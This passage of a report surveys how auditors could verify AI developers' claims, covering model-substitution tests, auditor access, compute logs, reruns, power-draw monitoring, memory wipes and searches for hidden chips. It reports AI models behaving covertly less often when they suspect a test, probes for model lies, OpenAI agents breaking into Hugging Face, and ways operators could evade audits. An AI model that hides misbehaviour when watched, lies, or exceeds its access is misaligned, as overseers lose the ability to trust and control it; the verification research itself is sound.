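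False alarms matter as much as misses. *KBF* (2026), which describes a test based on what a model does and does not know, treats false alarms as the main error to limit because a false accusation harms an honest company. Across 26 honest services, *API-TAIL* kept its false alarm rate to at most 6.9% by setting its threshold using 16 to 19 legitimate configurations of each model. Under the same conditions, an adapted version of the test from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) never detected a 10% substitution, although that test was designed to withstand hostile providers.

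The 69% figure assumes that the operator chooses at random which requests to divert. An operator that recognises the auditor's requests can send those to the genuine model and everything else to the substitute. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) points out that any audit restricted to a fixed public list of questions fails against such an operator, because the operator can compare incoming questions with the list. Auditors can counter this by asking questions that look like ordinary use.

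*One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes a test that generates new versions of everyday questions during the audit and compares the model's one-word answers with those from a trusted copy. The test is designed for operators that recognise known test questions, but it does not fully address those that imitate the genuine model's answers. *CertClaim* (2026) tests AI coding services against an operator that knows the method, and it takes its audit tasks from the same software projects that other customers are working on. This made the audit harder to recognise, and the test still separated genuine models from substitutes perfectly on those tasks.

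Even a reliable alarm does not prove that the operator swapped the model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) explains that this kind of test examines behaviour, so it cannot distinguish a different model from the same model running with undisclosed software, such as a search tool. For Claim A, the auditor would want to know about either, since extra software can also make the safety results irrelevant. The auditor therefore has good reason to demand an explanation after an alarm, but only weak grounds for a penalty.

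All these comparisons need a trustworthy reference. Anyone can run a copy of a model whose weights are public, but only the developer has copies of a secret model, so the auditor has to record its answers during an attested test run or obtain access to the weights.

### What access to the weights adds

Auditors with black-box access can send questions and read answers, while those with white-box access can also examine the model's weights and the intermediate results of its calculations. An auditor that can run the weights on its own hardware has a large advantage over a dishonest operator, who no longer sees the questions or relays the answers. The auditor still has to confirm that customers get the same model, but having the weights makes a test like the one in *API-TAIL* possible.

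*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measures how much different levels of access help an auditor. In one experiment, a dishonest developer answers a question with the model's response to a different input, chosen so that the prediction flips but still looks plausible. The auditor trains a small neural network, called a probe, to recognise such answers. The researchers trained 1,500 small yes-or-no models for the auditor to examine, and varied the probe's size, its access to each model and the number of questions asked.

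The probes' scores range from 0.5, which is guessing, to 1, which is perfect. A probe given only the model's predictions scored about 0.50, regardless of its size or the number of questions. Access to the model's raw score raised the probe's score by 0.08 on average, the last layer of the model's calculations added another 0.06, and the layer closest to the input another 0.05. Beyond about 100 questions per model, extra data made little difference. This result does not apply to canaries, because they give the auditor a true answer from another source, which the probe did not have.

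Access mattered much less for measuring a fairness gap. Asking more questions reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was large enough, while more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. A fairness gap is a difference between averages of the model's answers, so honest answers already contain the information the auditor needs.

Goyal and colleagues also trained probes to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A probe given one internal layer and trained on 100 examples scored 0.92, slightly better than one given only outputs and trained on 3,000. But probes with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to an average of 0.67 on kinds of lie absent from their training examples. An auditor can't know in advance what kind of lie to look for, so the lower figure is probably more relevant.

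These results are limited when the operator is the suspect, because an operator that supplies the model's internal data could falsify it. In the manipulation experiment, the developer used the wrong input but truthfully reported the model's internal calculations on that input. Goyal and colleagues argue that many layers are harder to fake consistently than one answer, which is plausible, but they did not test an operator that tries. Internal data is much stronger evidence if the auditor or an attested program runs the weights and extracts the data directly.

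Even if the operator is honest, the model may recognise the test, and access to internals addresses this problem too. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing organisation AVERI, makes this case. In an experiment with OpenAI's o3, researchers edited the reasoning the model writes before it acts. When they removed passages where the model considered that it might be in a test, the rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An auditor with black-box access cannot edit the reasoning, so it would see only the behaviour of a model that may suspect a test.

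A model can recognise a test without writing that down. Apollo Research cites Anthropic's analysis of Mythos Preview, which expressed awareness of being in a test 0.8% of the time, while its internal activity showed unexpressed awareness 6.5% of the time. Apollo therefore proposes that outside evaluators see the model's unedited reasoning and internal activity, be able to train it further, and get versions with fewer safeguards. If a company can suppress its model's awareness of tests for its own evaluations, outsiders should be able to do the same. Apollo has an interest in the outcome, since it tests models for the leading laboratories, but the experiments support its main point. Suppressing the model's awareness does not help, however, if the operator gives the evaluator a different model from the one customers use.

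Developers object that access exposes trade secrets and personal data, which is a reasonable concern. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which people used even ordinary access to infer a model's design, extract training data and copy its abilities. Someone who obtained the weights could run the whole model. Apollo Research replies that evaluators could work in isolated environments, but concedes that the technical details are unsettled. Part of this is already possible. In the test of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave, the auditors got scores from a secret model without receiving its weights. In principle, an approved program in the enclave could also read the model's internal activity and release only a result.

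For now, companies largely decide how much outsiders see. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three researchers from the evaluator METR carried out the only external investigation. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

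Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors and companies could bargain, and that a company unwilling to give access to its model's internals could offer more questions or computing power instead. This trade is sensible for measuring fairness when nobody doubts the answers. But if the auditor suspects the operator of falsifying them, more questions help little without access to the internals, unless the auditor can use the extra questions to plant more canaries.

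## Check the operator's record of its computing work

Claim B is that at most 20% of the operator's computing went to making models more capable. It is about how the operator used its chips, so an auditor can't settle it by questioning a model or examining its weights. The main evidence is a log of computing jobs, which the operator itself writes.

Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's task into checking declared compute, which the operator has reported, and undeclared compute, which it has not. For declared compute, the verifier has to confirm that the operator produced its models and their outputs the way it says, and that they have the properties the rule requires. For undeclared compute, the verifier has to confirm that the log accounts for everything the known data centres did and that no hidden ones exist. Hidden data centres and computing bought elsewhere need other methods, because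 the verifier can't attach instruments to machines it doesn't know about.

### From log entries to published shares

Dean and Larsen want each log entry to hold enough detail for an outsider to judge what the job was for. Every entry gives the user, the type of chip, the time and the number of GPU-hours (one GPU working for one hour). For a research job, the entry also lists the job's code and datasets, the jobs and AI agents it started, and any agent that started it. For a job that answers customers, the entry names the model, states whether the answers are later used in training, and includes the transcript unless the company has promised the customer not to keep one.

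AI classifiers and staff then sort the jobs to identify capabilities work. This includes experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering training data, training stronger models, and running existing models in support of any of these. The company converts hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on an H100. Otherwise it could make its capabilities share look smaller by using its best chips for that work. For example, if 20 of every 100 chip-hours go to capabilities, on chips three times as fast as the rest, the share is 20% by chip-hours but 43% by computation done.

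Dean and Larsen illustrate the result for a company under no restriction and for one that is holding back:

| Use of computing | No restriction | Holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, answers later used for training | 2% | 1% |
| Serving customers, other | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

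The top two rows make up the capabilities share, which is 66% without restriction and 20% with it. (The 1% is the difference between their total of 20% and the 19% for research.)

Each disclosure would also list possible mistakes, discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve, and an estimated error rate. Dean and Larsen want companies to make these disclosures where misreporting carries penalties, first in the safety frameworks they publish under California's SB 53 and later in financial disclosures. They expect chief executives and boards would then check their own figures more carefully. But they warn that jobs can be miscategorized without anyone explicitly lying, presumably because staff who know the limit will describe a borderline job in the most convenient way.

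Dean and Larsen also argue that this basic scheme is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a real limit would give companies a strong motive to get around it. They argue that additional measures could hold the error to about 6% even when companies have that motive. This figure comes from reasoning about a proposed scheme, not from a trial with an operator that was trying to cheat. Dean and Larsen published quickly because they consider the matter urgent, and they say they are not very confident in any given detail.

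If the 6% means six percentage points of a company's computing, the error is large for Claim B. A reported 18% could be 24%, and the auditor could confirm the claim only if the operator reported 14% or less. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, by a year. A company that reported 15% but used 21% would have 40% more computing for capabilities than the cap allows.

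An earlier proposal, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August, avoids some of the sorting. It suggests that companies use at least 70% of their computing for outside customers and 25% for safety research, and publish nearly all the code and results of that research. The auditor would check that the company published the work and would not have to decide whether it was really about safety. A company that did capabilities research in that portion would be funding work that also benefits its competitors. The minimum for safety research would start at about 5%. The proposal acknowledges that a company that has to publish its experiments may keep its best code out of them, which makes the safety research less relevant to its real models.

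### How many entries to check

Once the operator has committed to its log, the auditor can draw entries at random. Jobs vary in size, from 0.4 to 96,000 GPU-hours in Dean and Larsen's sample entries, so the auditor should weight the draw by GPU-hours. To do this, the auditor numbers every GPU-hour in the log, picks numbers at random and examines the job that each selected GPU-hour belongs to.

Suppose a log contains 10,000 jobs, and one mislabelled job accounts for 2% of the GPU-hours. If the auditor drew 150 jobs without weighting, it would include that job only 1.5% of the time. With 150 weighted draws, the chance is

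1 - (1 - 0.02)^150 = 95%

The result is the same if the 2% is spread over hundreds of small jobs. If the reviewer recognises only half of the mislabelled jobs drawn, the chance of detecting one on each draw falls from 0.02 to 0.01, and the chance of detecting at least one across the whole sample falls to 78%. Getting back to 95% would take 299 draws.

If an operator reports 18% but mislabels 2% of its GPU-hours, its true share is 20%, which is just within the limit. If it mislabels 3%, its true share is 21% and Claim B is false. In that case, 150 draws would find a mislabelled job 99% of the time, or 90% with the less perceptive reviewer.

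However, finding a mislabelled job doesn't show that the operator broke the limit, because honest companies also make mistakes. The auditor has to estimate how much of the log is wrong. If three of the 150 draws are mislabelled capabilities work, the best estimate is 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4% to 5.7%. The true capabilities share could then be anywhere from 18.4% to 23.7%. Narrowing this to about one point either way would take roughly 750 draws. With 150 draws, an auditor can therefore detect sloppy or dishonest labelling but can't yet tell whether an operator near the limit has crossed it.

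### Recording the traffic and rerunning a sample

The reviewer judges a job by its description, so somebody has to confirm that the description is true. One approach is to record the data that enters and leaves the machines, then run some of the logged jobs again. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a gateway device for the recording, placed on the connection between a data centre and the outside world. Combined with a rerun, the process would look like this:

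1. Taps on the cables copy all traffic in and out.
2. The device hashes the traffic and adds the time. The verifier keeps the hashes, while the operator keeps the data.
3. The operator states which job in its log accounts for each piece of traffic.
4. The verifier picks jobs at random, and the operator supplies the recorded inputs, the model and the code for each.
5. A separate cluster runs the job again.
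6. The verifier compares the new output with the recorded one. The hash from step 2 shows whether the operator has changed the recording since.

An operator that invents a job after the fact has to find traffic that matches it, and an operator that leaves out a job has traffic it cannot explain. The verifier needs to store only the hashes, not the operator's data.

If the operator controls the cluster in step 5, it could falsify the rerun just as it could the original, while a verifier in control could copy the operator's model and customer conversations. Baker and colleagues therefore call for small clusters that both sides can physically secure, but nobody has yet built one for this purpose. Proofs of inference could replace some reruns and keep the model secret. Anthropic suggests using them to help verify limits on the pace of AI development.

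Rerunning all of a large training job would take as much computing as the original, so the verifier would restart it from a saved state and repeat a short stretch. Baker and colleagues describe it as an open problem to detect code and data that the operator designed to pass such a partial rerun.

Where the taps are placed also matters. A tap on the data centre's outside connection doesn't record traffic between chips, so a hidden training run might leave no trace there until somebody used its result. Baker and colleagues consider taps between the chips, which would reveal far more. But the strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips, and nobody has yet worked out how to prove from the recorded traffic that a cluster ran only what its operator declared.

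A successful rerun shows that the logged code, applied to the logged data, produced the recorded output, but not what the job was for. If the operator labelled an experiment as safety research, a person or an AI classifier still has to read the code and decide whether the experiment also made the model more capable.

### Why honest reruns differ

Running the same model on the same question twice can give different answers, even with no deliberate randomness. Computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with the 1,000, rounding removes each 4 and the total is 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,010. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) attributes the variation between runs to this effect, together with the way GPUs schedule their work and group different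 customers' requests.

The differences are tiny, but they can give two honest runs different hashes, so the verifier has to compare the outputs themselves and allow a tolerance. Rounding can also change which word the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then be different. To handle this, the verifier can give its copy of the model the recorded answer up to each word and check only the next word.

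A dishonest operator can hide whatever work fits within the mismatch that the check tolerates. According to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, current prototypes accept a 1% mismatch as normal, so an undeclared model could write 1% of a server's output without raising suspicion. A reader replied that this is wrong because the 1% applies to the tokens within each answer. An answer written entirely by another model would contain far more mismatches.

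The reply is right if the verifier counts mismatches separately for each answer. An honest answer of 1,000 tokens would have about ten mismatches. If mismatches are independent, fewer than one honest answer in 20,000 would have 25 or more, while another model that disagreed on 10% of tokens would produce about 100. The operator could still change a few tokens of its choice in every answer. The reader therefore suggests also measuring how unlikely each mismatched token is, which would limit the operator to small departures from the declared model.

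Small departures matter because they can carry hidden information. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Generating the attempts takes a lot of computing, and an operator could do it with an undeclared model on monitored chips if it could get the results out. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* sets a target of reducing the capacity of such hidden channels to below 0.01%. That is a hundredth of the 1% mismatch rate, although the two figures measure slightly different things.

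Alves and colleagues remove the variation between runs instead of tolerating it. Their system, built at Eigen Labs, fixes the type of GPU, the driver, the software versions and the random seed, and uses routines that always add numbers in the same order. Two honest runs then give the same bytes, so even one byte that differs shows that an answer is false. The operator publishes an encrypted record of each answer, and for a set period anyone can demand a rerun. A committee then repeats the calculation inside enclaves, and the operator loses a deposit unless at least two thirds of the votes confirm its answer.

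Exact reruns would suit a compliance check well, but this design requires a lot of trust. It assumes that the enclaves are secure, which physical access can undermine, and that members holding two thirds of the committee's deposits are honest. The verifier also needs the same type of GPU as the operator. The system covers running a model but not training one.

### Measuring the current that a chip draws

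A verifier can also learn what a chip is doing from the electricity it uses. Baker and colleagues would use power sensors to estimate how much work the data centre did, then check that the declared jobs add up to that total. The estimate depends on knowing how efficiently each kind of job can run, which is still a research problem.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests whether the current a chip draws can reveal training when the chip is supposed to be answering questions or idle. Kimpson clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current for 23.4 hours. He fitted a statistical model to the current from permitted work and used it to flag anything different. He fitted it without any examples of training, so the method did not depend on the verifier guessing how an operator might disguise training.

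The check flagged at least 99.9% of five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. On a separate test day, Kimpson hid 188 episodes of training, the shortest lasting 5.1 seconds, among permitted work. The check caught all of them, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

Earlier detectors, which learned from labelled examples of training, were less reliable against unfamiliar disguises. Kimpson, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) identified training from a GPU's current with 97% accuracy. Against one disguise, their detection rate fell to between 48% and 88%, but a second test raised it to at least 98%. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) reached 98% using readings from the chip itself, but 43% against their hardest disguise.

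Kimpson's results come from a single GPU running a model with 168 million parameters, and he did not test an operator that adjusts its methods to defeat the detector. If every chip in a cluster of 10,000 raised one false alarm per 8.8 hours, the verifier would get more than 1,100 an hour, so it would have to combine readings from many chips or investigate only a sample of alarms.

The check also assumes that the verifier's reference recording contains only permitted work. Kimpson calls a failure loud if it sets off alarms during permitted work, so the verifier can see that something is wrong. Leaving idle time out of the reference caused a loud failure: the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the idle time. A silent failure misses training without raising an alarm. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training (90 seconds) to the 340 windows (about half an hour) that set the alarm threshold, detection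 of one kind of hidden training fell to zero.

Verifiers can catch some silent failures by running a known training job and checking whether the monitor raises an alarm. In one faulty setup, the monitor flagged only 0.17% of such training, so this test would have exposed the fault. With the 18 added windows, the monitor missed hidden training but still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training, so it would have passed the test. The verifier therefore has to control what the chip runs during the reference recording, as well as watch the probe.

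For Claim B, current measurements could reveal when an operator reports training as customer service or idle time, but they can't distinguish capabilities research from safety research if both involve training.

### Wiping a machine's memory

A hidden training job has to keep its partly trained model somewhere. If the operator regularly had to erase all memory and reload only approved files, the job would lose its progress each time, unless it could send the model out past the taps or keep it in memory that the wipe missed. The verifier then needs evidence that the operator erased everything.

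Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes a way to check that a machine's memory has been wiped without trusting the operator's hardware. The verifier sends a short random seed, from which the machine calculates enough data to fill its entire memory. The verifier then asks for the contents of random locations and allows almost no time to answer. A machine that kept something else in its memory would have to recalculate the missing data, and would be too slow. All parts of the system have to be full at the same time, or the operator could move files from one disk to another while wiping the first.

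The time limit in Amodo Design's calculation is one millisecond. In that time, its processor can perform about 40,900 of the at least 65,536 steps needed to recreate a missing piece of data. An operator with a processor twice as fast could therefore cheat unless the verifier chose a harder calculation, which would slow the wipe.

Amodo Design ran the method on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, and wiped more than 1,900 of its 2,000 megabytes of working memory and all of an attached drive. The company also measured the method's speed on a server with H200 chips and used the result to estimate wipe times for Nvidia's newer GB200 hardware. Wiping a GB200 tray, one of the computing units in a rack, would take about 43 minutes without its disks. With 15 terabytes of disk storage, it could take more than 24 hours. The test drive had an advertised speed of 4,000 megabytes a second but averaged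 about 160, so filling one terabyte took around an hour and 35 minutes.

The memory left unwiped holds the basic software the machine needs to carry out the wipe. Amodo Design expect to keep this memory below one gibibyte (about 1.07 gigabytes) in total, but they still have to shrink the software that runs the GPUs. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes and would not fit, but a compressed record of changes to an approved model might.

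Nobody has yet wiped a full rack this way. A daily wipe would take up about 3% of a machine's time if it lasted 43 minutes, which is tolerable, but all of it if it lasted 24 hours. Amodo Design are therefore looking into writing to several disks at once and into data centres that keep storage separate from the computing trays. They also need a way to wipe network switches, which have their own memory.

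### Approved models only, or training as well

Researchers disagree about what these methods should be used to enforce. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes two approaches. Inference-only verification aims to show that monitored chips are used only to run permitted models. Training verification would let some training continue and check that it stays within agreed limits, such as a cap on the computing used in a run. *AI 2040*, a plan for international control of AI, recommends starting with inference and adding verified training later. Lui considers inference-only verification useful but warns against devoting most of the technical and political effort to it.

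There are strong technical reasons to start with inference. The verifier can keep a list of approved models and rerun a sample of answers. Any work that doesn't match the list is a violation, whatever its purpose. Training is harder to check because the verifier has to judge new code and data for every run. Kimpson's reference recordings also work best when the range of permitted work is narrow.

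David (in Somerville) (2026) notes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that verification tools are not ready to deploy, so a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Working tools would allow the data centres to operate again. If inference checks are ready sooner, customers could keep using existing models while researchers work on the other checks.

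However, this arrangement may not last. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* guesses that developers would need at least a year to find training methods that work around its proposed restrictions, unless AI is rapidly speeding up the research. It argues that a year could be enough for governments to prepare more robust checks built into the chips. Inference-only verification would then be a temporary measure, which would support Lui's case for working on alternatives at the same time.

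Stopping training also doesn't stop all progress. AI Futures Project notes that even if companies had to spend all their computing on outside customers, they might generate training data in advance, and their staff could keep making models more efficient to run. Lifland warns that delaying large training runs while research on better methods continues would build up a stock of unused ideas. Progress could then jump when training resumed, and others could steal the ideas in the meantime.

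Inference-only verification alone cannot establish Claim B, because running an approved model can be capabilities work. The operator's coding agents may be designing its next model, and answers to customers may become training data. The auditor therefore has to know which model produced the outputs, who used them, and for what.

The approach could still reduce the auditor's work. The operator could reserve 80% of its computing for outside customers, let the auditor monitor those chips, and use the remaining 20% as it liked. Nobody would then have to sort research jobs by purpose. But in Dean and Larsen's example of a company that is holding back, 11% of computing goes to research that does not improve capabilities, and some of that research is likely to involve training. The operator would have to fit that research into the unmonitored 20%, leaving less computing for its capabilities work,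 or ask the auditor to sort those jobs by purpose.

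## Look for computers and models left out of the record

Rerunning jobs, measuring current and wiping memory all start from machines the operator has shown the auditor. An auditor sampling from the operator's list can't pick a machine or job that is missing from it, so the verifier also needs a count that doesn't come from the operator.

The verifier has to look for unrecorded models by counting computers. A model with a trillion parameters fits on a portable disk drive, so nobody can search for it directly. But training it, or serving it to many users, takes chips, which are expensive, give off a lot of heat and come from very few companies. If the verifier can account for the operator's chips and the hours they ran, the operator has little capacity left to train or serve a model missing from the record.

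In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that the proposals focus more on controlling chips already under monitoring than on tracking new chips or finding hidden ones. As the computing power needed for a violation falls, they expect the search for hidden sites to be the first part of verification to fail.

### Sources for an independent count

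| Source | What it can reveal | Smallest installation that shows up | Who could falsify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production and sales records | How many chips a buyer received | One chip in principle, though small errors add up | Chip makers, resellers and smugglers |
| Serial numbers and location checks | A chip that has moved or stopped reporting | One chip | Anyone who extracts the chip's secret key |
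| Counts on site | Chips installed at a known address | One chip | The operator, between visits |
| Financial records | Spending on chips, buildings and power | Unknown | The operator and its suppliers |
| Electricity | Steady loads with no declared cause | About 25 kW (16 H100s) on its own meter | The utility, or an operator with its own generator |
| Satellite images | Cooling equipment and construction | About 10 MW (10,000 H100s) | The site's owner, by disguising it |

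Production records are the best starting point because the supply chain depends on so few companies. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and one firm, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore recommends tracking chips rather than hoping to detect secret data centres.

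New chips are easier to track than those already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is, and 404 Media's *Researchers are hunting America for hidden datacenters* reported that Epoch AI's map of data centres covered an estimated 15% of delivered AI computing in November 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten think more work could trace many of the other 4.5 million chips, leaving around a million. If those were all H100s working together, they could perform 10^27 operations in about two weeks, ten times the amount of training computation at which California's SB 53 applies, but they probably belong to many different owners.

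A sales record shows only where a chip went first. Inspectors can track the chip after that by matching serial numbers and leaving cameras on site. A chip could also report its own location by answering a challenge from a server that times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within a millisecond of the challenge comes from at most 150 kilometres away. The chip signs the reply with a key, so anyone who extracts the key can answer from elsewhere. Attestation has the same weakness. Rahman (2026) notes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that a large number of chips going silent would itself alert the authorities.

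### A worked reconciliation

Suppose the developer behind Claim B declares 294,000 chips, which could provide about 99 million chip-hours in two weeks. The auditor compares the declared count with the number of chips that chip makers delivered. The figures are invented, with every chip treated as an H100 and 95% error margins.

| Item | Chips | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered, from the makers' sales records | 320,000 | ±2,000 |
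| Failed and scrapped | -12,000 | ±3,000 |
| Resold, from the buyers' records | -8,000 | ±1,000 |
| Installed, from counts on site | -294,000 | ±1,000 |
| Unaccounted for | 6,000 | ±3,900 |

If the errors are independent, the margin on the remainder is the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(2,000² + 3,000² + 1,000² + 1,000²) ≈ 3,900

Between 2,100 and 9,900 chips are therefore missing. To convert them into training capacity, the auditor needs a speed. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, assumes that an H100 can perform 1,979 trillion operations a second and that training achieves 40% of this. In a year of 31.5 million seconds, 6,000 chips would perform

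6,000 × 1.979 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 31.5 million ≈ 1.5 × 10^26 operations

with a range of about 0.5 to 2.5 × 10^26. If a rule banned unreported training runs above 10^26 operations, the missing chips could reach the limit in about eight months. At the low end of the range they would need nearly two years.

The same remainder matters less for Claim B. If the developer reports 18% and all 6,000 missing chips did capabilities work, the true share is 19.6%, still within the limit. Reaching 20% would take 7,350 missing chips, which is within the error range, so the auditor can neither confirm the claim nor reject it.

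The entry for failed chips has the widest margin and is the easiest for the operator to falsify. If the operator scrapped 6,000 chips but reported 12,000, 12,000 are missing and the true share could be 21.2%. The auditor can reduce this risk by asking to see the dead chips, or by having the maker take them back and record their serial numbers. A remainder can have innocent causes, such as chips in transit or a resale that two companies recorded differently, so it is a reason to search but not proof of a violation.

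Financial records may help find hidden computers. At Rahman's prices, an H100 costs about $50,000 with its server and networking, so buying 6,000 of them would take about $300 million out of somebody's accounts. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism* proposes combining procurement records with other data to find hidden sites, much as banks look for money laundering. The paper reports no results, and the method could miss purchases made through a related company.

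### Searching for the missing chips

Analysts identify large data centres in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that 10,000 H100s fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres but need cooling towers or large chillers, which are rare on buildings of that size. With 1,000 chips, the equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's. A hundred chips fit in a shipping container with ordinary air conditioning. In one test, software for recognising data centres found every site above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. The 10 MW threshold rests on this single analysis, which assumes that nobody is trying to hide the building. Koopmanschap and Barten say that even sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips cannot be ruled out if they are deliberately concealed.

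Electricity use can reveal much smaller sites. Parshall calculates that 16 H100s with their cooling use about 26 kW, as much as 20 American homes. Most businesses use less power at night, while training runs around the clock. In a sample of 796 buildings that averaged more than 50 kW, only six had an average load above 90% of their peak. If that sample is typical, about 3,700 American buildings of this size would be false leads, but a national model of the building stock gives an estimate of about eight.

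Utilities have found hidden loads of this size before. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s, at sites that Parshall estimates used 20 to 40 kW each. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the power entering each part of its network with the total on its customers' meters, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%. An operator that pays for its power would leave no gap between the two figures, so the utility would have to notice its pattern of use instead.

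A small installation behind the meter of a large factory might go unnoticed. Parshall assumes that it would if the host used at least five times as much power, and estimates that about 235,000 American sites could each hide 16 H100s this way. The operator did not write the list of those sites, so random sampling works again. A hidden run of 10^26 operations would need about 130 such installations to finish in two years. Around 2,650 random inspections a year would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them in that time. For comparison, OSHA, the US workplace-safety regulator, does about 30,000 inspections a year.

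If inspectors recognise hidden chips only half the time, they need about twice as many visits. A run of 10^25 operations needs only 13 installations, so finding it takes more inspections, about 24,000 a year. These figures are calculations rather than field results. They assume accurate meters and leave out operators that generate their own power.

### Training split into small pieces

Splitting a training run across many sites used to be impractical because the chips had to exchange data constantly. In newer methods, each site trains its own copy of the model and exchanges updates only occasionally. Rahman modelled this for sites with at most 16 H100s' worth of computing power, the largest size that could go unregistered under a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works. The hardware would cost $1.6 million for a run of 10^24 operations, $31 million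 for 10^25 and $3.8 billion for 10^26. The largest run would be so inefficient that its model would be only as good as one from a centralized run a fifth of the size.

The estimates for large runs are uncertain. The largest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10^23 operations, so the estimate for a run of 10^26 operations extrapolates about 200-fold. Rahman's model needs about 4,700 sites for that run, while Parshall's revision, which assumes faster connections, needs about 120 to 300. With 4,700 sites among the 235,000 possible hosts, about 75 random visits a year would be enough, but inspectors would need many more if the run used only 120 to 300.

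Rahman expects monitoring of internet traffic to fail, because the traffic is encrypted and can be small. He favours chip registers, whistleblower programmes and limits on the memory, as well as the speed, of unregistered clusters. According to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), the memory limit would nearly double the cost of a hidden run and require five times as many sites. The chips used in a split run also remain in their makers' sales records. Because splitting a run wastes computing, the operator needs more chips and so has more to account for.

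Rented chips are a different problem, because they appear in the cloud company's inventory and not in the operator's. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose a way to find training runs that a customer has divided among accounts or providers:

1. Each provider records every job's total operations, its speed and the speed of the connections between its machines.
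2. If any of the three exceeds a threshold, the provider marks the job as possible training and reports it to a central body with a code for the customer.
3. The central body adds up each customer's marked jobs that ran one after another, and those that ran at the same time and exchanged data.
4. If the total exceeds the limit or the combined speed is too high, it orders an inspection.

For a limit of 10^26 operations, they suggest marking any single job of 10^24 operations or more. An operator could stay under that size by splitting a run into short jobs, but splitting doesn't make the run slower, so a speed threshold can still catch it. They would set the speed threshold low enough that a run staying under it would need at least three years to reach the limit. That threshold equals roughly 500 to 1,100 H100s at full speed, depending on the number format.

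Seferis and Fist report no measured detection rates. Their argument assumes that fewer than ten providers can host such work, and that these providers know who their customers are and share what they know. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that detection is difficult without such sharing. Seferis and Fist also say their method fails when parallel jobs hardly need to communicate. They thought this unlikely for large models, citing experiments with up to a billion parameters. Rahman cites a more recent run with 72 billion parameters that compressed the data it exchanged 146-fold with negligible loss of quality, which makes their view less safe to rely on.

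### When the operator is a state

A company depends on chip dealers, utilities, banks and cloud providers, and its government can compel all of them to hand over their records. To falsify the reconciliation above, the company would need several of them to tell the same lie. A state can order them to lie, and it also runs the customs service, can close its airspace and can build its own power stations. It does not control satellites or, if it imports its chips, the foreign makers' delivery records. A state that makes its own chips controls those records too, although Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for the most advanced chips infeasible today.

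States can also afford to hide computers in unusual places. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines a hypothetical seabed site with 100,000 H100s, drawing 150 to 200 MW. In most coastal waters, its heat would change the surface temperature by less than natural variation does. Underwater microphones would have to be within about 5 to 20 kilometres to detect the site, which probably means inside the state's territorial waters.

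Building the site would be much harder to hide than running it. Only about 60 ships lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can lay the power cables required. Outsiders can track these ships. Repairs would also attract attention. When Meta trained a model on 16,384 GPUs, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, a site with 100,000 GPUs would have one every half hour. Teague and colleagues conclude that underground sites and ordinary industrial buildings are more likely hiding places.

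*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that, even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, states could verify rules on AI work in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. This is more plausible for large sites than for small ones.

### Nuclear and chemical precedents

Nuclear inspectors also deal with both declared and undeclared items. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes how states declare the amount and location of their nuclear material, and inspectors check those declarations with on-site measurements.

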